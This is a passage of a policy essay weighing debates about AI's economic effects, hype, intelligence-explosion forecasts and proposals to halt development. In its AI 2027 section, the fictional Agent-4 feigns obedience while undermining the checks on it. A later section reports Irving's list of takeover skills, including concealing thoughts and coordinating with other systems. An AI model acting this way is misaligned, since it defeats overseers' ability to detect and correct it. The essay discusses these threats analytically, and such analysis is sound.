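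But much of that revenue now comes from taxes on wages, so Congress would first have to find another source. Small savings may also be worth less than the founders suggest. A household with $20,000 in shares would have $200,000 if the shares rose tenfold, and a 4 percent return on that is only $8,000 a year. Output would have to rise a hundredfold before the same household could live comfortably on its shares, unless prices fell a great deal. Barnett and colleagues regard a tenfold increase as a very conservative estimate, but people without savings would still depend entirely on politics.

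The founders trust politics because wealthy people have not managed to abolish progressive taxes or welfare programmes. But those programmes grew while employers needed workers and governments needed the taxes they paid. Citizens whose labour nobody needs may have less influence. Qatar's government supports citizens who do little of the country's work, but excludes the migrants who do most of it from most welfare benefits. A person's share therefore depends on what the state decides. The founders limit their reassurance to citizens of rich democracies, and concede that people elsewhere who own nothing might starve. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* notes that the company has offered no detailed plan for job losses. Barnett told reporters that much greater wealth would outweigh the losses. A government that believed his forecast would have good reason to spread capital ownership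 and reform its taxes before wages fell.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) justifies acceleration mainly by its benefits to billions of people now alive, such as faster medical progress, and its case does not depend on the distant future. This gives planners a reason to count the harm done by delay, since a patient who dies waiting for a cure loses as much as one who dies in an accident. But a catastrophe would also kill people now alive, which is why Shulman and Thornley could also argue for prevention without relying on future generations.

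### The case against hype

Bender and Hanna made their case in the 2025 book *The AI Con*. Publishers Weekly's review quotes their view that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality". In *Beyond the Hype*, they describe the book as an inquiry into who benefits from the hype and what harm companies do under cover of it.

They object even to the term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 1950s funding proposal, which used it as a single label for a mixture of research projects. People now apply it to programs that play chess, translate text, predict protein shapes or supposedly identify criminals from photographs. The shared label suggests a single powerful technology, so a good product can make a worthless one seem credible.

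In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Hanna summed up the book's view of work as being that AI will not take people's jobs but will make them worse. Employees have to supervise chatbots or work around them, and some employers lay people off and hire them back as gig workers. In *Working 9 to Hype* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2026), an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna argue that chief executives who blame layoffs on AI are distracting attention from discrimination and the spread of gig work.

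The education writer Audrey Watters extends the criticism to Narayanan and Kapoor. In her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argued that AI still does not work as advertised, and that people who predict doom exaggerate its abilities and ignore society's capacity to respond. But she distrusts the word "normal", because it makes AI sound like the next step in inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers in post-war America designed automation to suit the companies and government agencies that paid for it. She thinks forecasts of doom, abundance and normality all encourage people to believe they have no choice.

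Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technology, gave a talk the same month and was much less hostile to the tools. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, agrees that the media are full of hype but thinks its influence is limited. In his account, hype leads people to experiment, and they then keep only what they find useful. He told an audience of historians that AI tools had already proved useful for historical research. This account fits best when people choose their own tools. Vinsel notes that when a manager imposes a tool, the staff have to live with the manager's decision.

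In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue that hype could do harm even if every claim in it were true, because it helps the industry concentrate power and resources, spread AI quickly through every sector and keep the public from deciding AI's direction. They therefore think that teaching people to spot false claims is the wrong remedy, and call for organised opposition to the companies. Bender and Hanna also want organised resistance, but they put more faith in educating the public.

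### Claims that the capabilities of 2026 refute

Bender calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and told Hendrix that making them larger would not make them smarter. This is no longer a tenable description of what AI can do. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so text that merely resembled mathematics would have failed.

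The critics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The phrase likens a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without understanding them. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, co-author Margaret Mitchell has since said that the phrase does not apply to "AI systems", as distinct from language models. Schools, employers and criminals use complete systems, so a government has to plan for what those systems can do, even while philosophers debate whether a model understands anything.

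Hanna's scepticism about automated science now looks too broad, at least for mathematics. The claim in *The AI Con* that "driverless" taxis usually need help from remote drivers is also weaker than it sounds, because a car that gets advice from a person when it is stuck still drives itself the rest of the time. How much labour the company has replaced depends on how many cars each remote worker looks after.

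Watters's claim that AI does not work as advertised is harder to assess, since companies advertise so many things. A chatbot sold to schools as a tutor may well fail to teach, but the claim is out of date as a general statement about AI in late 2026. She also says that people who fear superintelligence exaggerate. That has become harder to defend when it comes to AI's abilities in mathematics and hacking, although these people may still be wrong about extinction.

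These errors affect planning, because someone who thinks AI barely works will not prepare for harms that only capable AI could cause. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the political left has ceded the debate to the right by mocking or ignoring AI. By September, Futrelle (2026) was urging readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to fear AI and regulate it aggressively, in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Bender and Hanna have not joined this movement. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), they criticise leading Democrats for drawing closer to both the technology industry and "AI safety" advocates, whom they call grifters.

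People can reject the idea of superintelligence and still want to restrain the companies pursuing it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames recent dangers on reckless experiments by laboratories that believe in superintelligence, and calls for outside intervention.

### Labour protection and refusal

Many of the critics' claims about power do not depend on how capable AI is. Bender says that teachers assign essays to make students think, not because the world needs more essays. A model that writes better essays only makes it more tempting for students to skip the thinking. Even if AI transcribes a medical appointment perfectly, the question of who may keep the recording remains. And an executive can blame AI for a layoff that had another cause, however good AI becomes.

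The critics' programme starts in the workplace. Bender told Hendrix that laws protecting the right to organise are an important kind of AI regulation. Hanna's main example is the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in film and television. Some journalists' unions have also negotiated limits on generative AI. In April 2026, staff at the news organisation ProPublica walked out for 24 hours after managers refused to rule out AI-related layoffs, according to Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Hanna also points to privacy laws that workers have used to resist surveillance, and to new associations of low-paid workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies.

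In daily life, Bender and Hanna recommend what Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* (2025) calls "strategic refusal". Hanna wants teachers to redesign classes so students have less reason to use chatbots. For public services, Bender proposes questions officials can ask without knowing how the software works. The first is whether the output could sensibly follow from the input. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face does not show whether someone is a criminal. Officials would then ask who did the work behind the training data, whether the tests match the intended use, who benefits, and what people can do if the system harms them.

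This procedure is more useful than rejecting AI as a whole. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that protesters who treat AI as a single agent reinforce the companies' hype. Bender's questions let an emergency service reject software that ranks callers by urgency but accept software that translates for them. Refusing a good tool means losing its benefits, as Vinsel's historians would point out, but a school that waits a year can usually change its mind more easily than one that has already replaced its teachers.

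Barnett and colleagues would say that refusal cannot stop automation. Even if they are right that someone will build the technology, most of the critics' programme concerns the terms on which people use it. The screenwriters changed what studios could do with language models without preventing anyone from developing them.

Their success did depend in one respect on what AI could do, because the studios in 2023 could not make films without them. A strike puts less pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with software. If AI continues to improve, unions will probably get better terms by negotiating now than by waiting until the threat to jobs is beyond dispute. Critics who tell workers that AI is mostly hype may therefore encourage them to delay the bargaining those critics recommend.

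## The view that an intelligence explosion is near

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have decades to notice and correct its mistakes with AI. People who think an intelligence explosion is near expect a few years at most, because they believe AI will soon do most of the research that improves AI. Some of them want to prepare society for many kinds of upheaval at once, while others want to prevent the explosion.

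### How AI research could speed itself up

Human researchers have so far set the pace of AI progress. They think of a better training method, write the code, run the experiments and use the results to build the next model. As AI takes over more of these steps, a company gets more research from the same staff, and that research produces a better model, which can do still more of the work.

A technology can speed up research on its own successors without causing an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the photocopier as an example. The first successful office copier, sold from 1959, saved researchers, including those designing the next copier, trips to the library. But the effect on copier design faded almost at once.

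Whether AI progress explodes or slows down depends on whether doubling research effort at least doubles software performance. Suppose the first doubling of performance takes 12 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, which add up to less than 48 months however many there are, so progress explodes until it reaches some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes a third longer than the last, progress slows down. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research effort has usually more than doubled software performance, and they put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

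### A century in a decade

Their larger claim, that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years, does not depend on this loop. They start with how fast the supply of machine thinking is growing. When they wrote, in March 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore run 10 × 2.5, or 25, times as many copies each year, while human research effort was growing by about 4 percent a year. This difference in growth matters little while AI contributes only a small part of all research, but it becomes decisive once AI contributes as much as people do.

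MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much research effort a century in a decade would require. Ten times as much would not be enough, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. An equation from growth economics includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*⁰·⁷⁵ ÷ *A*²·⁴

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. Technology grows at a steady rate only if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom. When effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology therefore grows by 4 × 0.75 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year.

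Progress at ten times that speed means growth of 12.5 percent a year. To reach this rate immediately, *S*⁰·⁷⁵ must rise tenfold, so *S* must rise about 21.5-fold. To keep that rate as discoveries get harder, effort must then grow by 40 percent a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600-fold. In practice, effort could not jump all at once, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume about one doubling a year, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase over the decade.

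They expect far more than that. In their conservative scenario, there is no feedback loop, and training runs have stopped getting bigger by the time AI matches human research effort. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which by the equation amounts to more than 300 years of progress. They put the chance of an explosion this century at over 50 percent and think it could well start by 2035.

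Such speed would be dangerous even if every new technology were useful, because people cannot think or negotiate ten times faster. If the century after 1925 had taken ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

### The AI 2027 scenario

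*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, tells the story of an intelligence explosion at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. During 2027, it automates all its coding and then develops superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at virtually every cognitive task.

OpenBrain tries to train its models to share human values, but each generation is harder to supervise than the last. One model, Agent-4, appears to obey while working against the company. It undermines the checks on its behaviour and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. By then OpenBrain consists largely of AI systems, and its few remaining managers have less and less influence over them. Because the story is specific, a planner can test plans against it. For example, a parliament that needs a year to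 pass a law could not respond to one milestone before the next arrived.

The forecasters have changed their dates several times. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. Newspapers reported a delay, and the AI Futures Project said their articles contained substantial errors (*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). By April, his median had moved earlier, to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

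The largest change came in November, days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Each of them gives a probability between 35 and 65 percent that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

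Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so much acceleration by November below 4 percent. The surprise is a reason to take short timelines more seriously, but also to distrust the model behind them, which the team was still trying to correct when it published the new dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

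### Preparing for more than AI takeover

Many people who expect superintelligence think everything depends on alignment, that is, on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. If alignment fails, AI takes over, and if it succeeds, AI can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this all-or-nothing view. They regard AI takeover as a major danger, but expect an explosion to bring many other decisions that are hard to reverse:

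- *Destructive technologies*: Cheaper gene synthesis would lower the skill needed to make a biological weapon. One lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.
- *Concentrated power*: A dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. Loyal AI could replace both.
- *Lasting entrenchment of values*: A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep restoring it, so that its ideology never drifted.
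- *Digital minds*: Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. If some systems deserved political rights, giving each copy a vote would hand power to whichever copied itself fastest.
- *Space*: The first country or company to exploit resources beyond Earth could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone.
- *Competition*: If reckless countries grow faster, careful ones may lower their standards to keep up, or hand more and more decisions to AI.
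- *Public reasoning*: AI could argue persuasively for any falsehood. People might also become so suspicious of it that they ignored good advice.

They add the challenge of sharing enormous new wealth, and expect further problems that nobody has yet imagined.

Some of this work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, a large new programme to search for drugs by hand would achieve little. But MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave a problem to later AI only if that AI will arrive before the problem does and no good opportunity to solve the problem will disappear in the meantime.

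A seizure of power fails the first condition because a small group could take over a country with AI of intermediate ability and would then control the more capable AI that followed. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough for AI to help, so they see limited value in preparing for it now.

Agreements to share power fail the second condition. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will reach superintelligence first, both might promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one country has reached superintelligence first, it has no reason to sign. Similarly, machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for reckless companies only as long as those companies need them.

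Governments can also prepare by making sure they can use AI when they need it. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments could change the security rules and train staff before a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, to mark the start of the explosion.

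They argue that much of this would cost little if the explosion never comes, and compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke has appeared under the kitchen door. Training officials or drafting a treaty on space would cost little, but they also propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which would be expensive whether or not an explosion comes.

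One proposed way to slow the explosion is to start it earlier. Faster research now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so change at the peak would be easier to manage. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone regard any such acceleration as reckless.

### The case for stopping development

Yudkowsky and Soares belong to this group. They and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the argument step by step in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at human ability. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The paper also argues that a superintelligent system will very probably pursue goals, and that current methods will very probably give it the wrong ones.

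The last step in the argument is that AI systems with the wrong goals would be lethal. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that such systems would rearrange the world for their own strange purposes, and that people would die as a side effect. The argument is about future systems that are smarter than people, so it does not imply that today's chatbots could kill everyone.

If the argument is right, adaptation cannot protect society from this danger. Engineers made aircraft safer by investigating crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate a failure that killed everyone. The AI safety researcher David Krueger therefore argues in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (Krueger, 2026) that all other work on resilience is pointless if humanity dies out.

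The founders of Mechanize would reply that people will be able to find and fix faults while AI systems are still only moderately powerful. If this stage lasts twenty years, developers can learn from many failures, but in an intelligence explosion it might last months. The case for stopping therefore becomes stronger the faster people expect AI to improve.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt all work that could produce superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that states should back the treaty with military force as a last resort if diplomacy fails. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for prohibition now instead of after another warning.

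Geoffrey Irving reaches a similar conclusion with less certainty. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he writes that an AI system would need only four skills to do so: hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts and coordinating with other systems. Irving thinks these are very close to what companies deliberately train AI to do.

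Irving uses 50 percent as a rough figure to express how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now. Cowen also starts from the premise that the future is unknown, but concludes that society should go ahead with AI development.

Open disputes do not by themselves lead to a figure of 50 percent. Suppose there are five independent disputes, each equally likely to turn out well or badly. The probability of catastrophe is about 3 percent if all five must turn out badly to cause it, and about 97 percent if one is enough. The figure therefore depends on how the disputes combine, which people also disagree about. Irving could answer that even 3 percent would justify a pause. Many people would agree when the risk is to everyone alive, provided a pause would work.

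In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving is fairly optimistic that AI could be slowed down. He says that agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and national leaders, might be enough. He adds that company heads do not want to hear the case for slowing down unilaterally.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI 2027 team has proposed a plan to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Axios that the extra years would give society time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises.

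### Whether the acceleration would stall

However clever the researchers are, drug trials have to wait for patients to respond, and factories take time to build. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, a key American meeting on approving Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

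MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI researchers would design better experiments, get more out of old data and use simulations where possible. They allow for the remaining delays by raising the required increase in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario still provides a thousand times more than that.

This margin depends on the equation. In a footnote, they consider a version in which extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for results, so progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this version. Past data cannot settle which equation is right, because no economy has had close to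 ten million times today's research effort.

They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine barely improved. This makes the headline claim easier to defend but less useful to a health ministry, which needs to know about medicine. They do not claim that incomes would double within the decade, since new technologies take time to spread.

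Bottlenecks could also slow the feedback loop within AI companies. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added to its model the time needed to train a new system before an improvement takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A delay of a few months, though important to a company, would give a legislature little extra time.

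### Plans that depend on one path

A government that had tied its plans to the AI 2027 team's dates would have relaxed in January 2026 and hurried in November. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than an explosion in 2027 would allow, or if it fails when 2027 passes without one. Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's measures avoid the second problem, because trained officials and agreed limits on power would still be useful in 2035. They do less well on the first, since treaties and new institutions can take years.

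A halt to development, by contrast, could start quickly if the leading companies agreed, but if no explosion was coming, society would lose years of benefits for nothing. Governments could reduce this loss by negotiating a treaty now and bringing it into force at a trigger, such as AI doing half of AI research.

Outsiders would have to verify that trigger, which they cannot yet do reliably. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. The trigger would also have to come early enough, as with the Dutch flood barriers. If inspectors need a year to set up their work and the explosion takes six months, a trigger at the start of the explosion is too late. Irving would add that evidence clear enough to convince everyone may never arrive in time.

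### Lasting harm from emergency powers

To enforce a ban, governments would probably have to inspect data centres, restrict research and threaten countries that refused to take part. A military strike on a rival's data centre could start the kind of war planners hope to avoid. *The God Test* describes a related dilemma, in which AI creates a need for power above the level of nations but is also such an effective tool of surveillance and control that people should hesitate to hand over that power.

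MacAskill and Moorhouse see similar dangers in merging all advanced AI development into one project. A single project would have less reason to cut corners on safety, but whoever ran it could gain enormous power. They also warn that a global government might last extremely long, because it would have no rivals and could use AI to entrench itself.

Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence also threatens freedom. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a discussion with Malo Bourgon of MIRI, covers the unprecedented power that superintelligence would give to whoever controlled it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because a government that takes emergency powers now would put freedom at risk long before superintelligence could.

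The argument for making agreements early also applies to these powers. Before anyone knows who will hold them, legislators could agree that the powers will cover only the largest training runs and expire unless parliament renews them. Expiry dates protect against a government that exaggerates the danger. But they also allow a ban to lapse while the danger remains, perhaps because several quiet years have persuaded voters that it was never real.

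## How quickly AI capability becomes social change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades to pass between a new AI capability and its full effect on society. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion think this delay could shrink to a few years or less. The length of the delay determines how long a government has to act once it sees what AI can do.

If diffusion is slow, AI will keep improving on tests while most firms make only light use of it and people remain the bottleneck in most work. According to Sarma and colleagues, supporters of fast diffusion expect highly capable AI to remove the obstacles to adoption itself, by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. They also expect competition to push reluctant firms to adopt it. If they are right, each generation of AI should take over some of the steps that held back the previous one.

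"Slow" can mean very different things. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Few economists would call that slow, because doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year.

Current productivity data can't settle the whole dispute. Supporters of fast diffusion argue that the data are of little use for predicting the effects of AI that matches people at most work, because no such AI exists yet. The data are a better guide to the next few years.

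### Capability in late 2026

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). But OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

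Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought discovering something new might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. In mathematics, the difference in difficulty turned out to be small.

AI has done much worse at research whose results a computer cannot check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

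The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They fixed faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the team repeated one of the tests.

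Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. But some of their objections do not depend on taste. For example, one agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem and concluded that no method of that type could work.

Ordinary peer review can give a more favourable picture. Scientific American reported that a system called the AI Scientist had produced a passable machine-learning paper in 15 hours for about $140, although its work contained invented references and duplicated figures. Only one of the three papers its developers submitted to a conference workshop scored well enough for acceptance. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When the organisers of one leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

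### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. This would explain the contrast between the proofs and the rejected papers. Developers can train a model on proofs that a checker has verified, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a research question is worth asking or an experiment is convincing.

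The explanation is probably incomplete, because the agents also failed at things that are easy to check. Both exceeded the conference's page limit and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the agents lose track of instructions over a long project, and developers may be able to fix that without solving the harder problem of judgement.

Even good judgement may be partly checkable. The AI reviewers identified many of the same flaws as the human graders, so developers might be able to use such reviews to train AI systems to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

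It is also unclear how much open-ended research an intelligence explosion needs. A company might make rapid progress by having agents improve measurable scores, such as how quickly a model trains. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to an older or newer model and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script, another task whose result anyone could check with a timer. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight.

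Newer models still fall short on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), also from Epoch AI, concludes from early evidence that AI cannot. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026), the best model scored only 12 percent on a test of valuable professional work.

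These results do not show whether the gap has narrowed. That would take repeated tests of the same kind, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly. A low score can also go out of date quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026.

### Use by firms and workers

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, the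 same share as before.

These figures fit the slow view better than the fast one, because most people with access to AI have not reorganised their work around it. But the figures are only counts of users, and one heavy user may matter more than fifty occasional ones.

Spending has grown much faster. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. This is partly because some customers now spend far more per person. At one software company, monthly spending on a single AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while the number of code changes each developer submitted rose only about 1.7-fold. AI companies' revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much more their customers produce.

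Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from a few sectors that can profit from the best models, rather than from the whole economy. If they are right, a few occupations could change rapidly while national averages change little. A labour ministry would then need data on individual occupations to see where people need help.

### Productivity in software development

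Software development is the best place to look for fast diffusion of AI, because AI is unusually good at writing code, developers were early adopters, and a company can install a new coding tool in minutes.

In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they used AI, though they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Studies that rely on people's own estimates of their productivity therefore deserve some suspicion.

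*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured output at a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double it within a year. The researchers counted *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for other events at the company by comparing these changes with those of colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

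The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. The study's main estimate of AI's own contribution is a factor of 1.46. The pull requests also became larger on average, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in newer code but by only about 12 percent in code from before 2022, and the gain in older code could be due to chance. An organisation with a lot of old software may therefore gain less.

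Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. The company also put no limit on AI spending, and He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

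| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Published releases | 1.3 times |

People don't seem to be using more software as a result. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where gains could be larger.

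Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from stage to stage with a *weak-link* model, in which the people who review and publish code limit how much finished software AI can add. They estimate a low *elasticity of substitution* (0.25) between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for that effort.

A simplified example shows how strong this limit can be. Let *X* be the code AI supplies and *H* the human effort available to review it, both starting at 1 and with equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

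finished output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Output starts at 1. If AI supplies twice as much code (*X*) and human effort (*H*) stays the same, output rises to about 1.21. Even with unlimited code, output rises only to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. But if code and reviewing capacity both double, output doubles. The debate about diffusion is largely about whether AI will learn to supply *H* as well as *X*.

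At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI spread to code review within about a year. The share of pull requests that an automated system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. This is some evidence for the view that AI capability quickly becomes social change. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but reversals are a crude measure of quality. People also left written comments on only about 21 percent of changes, down from 39 percent, so some faults may have gone unnoticed.

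### Jobs and economic growth

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with well over 100 million workers. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the usual trend.

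Layoff counts can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, as Bender and Hanna complain. It may also use AI to avoid hiring, which the count misses because nobody loses a job.

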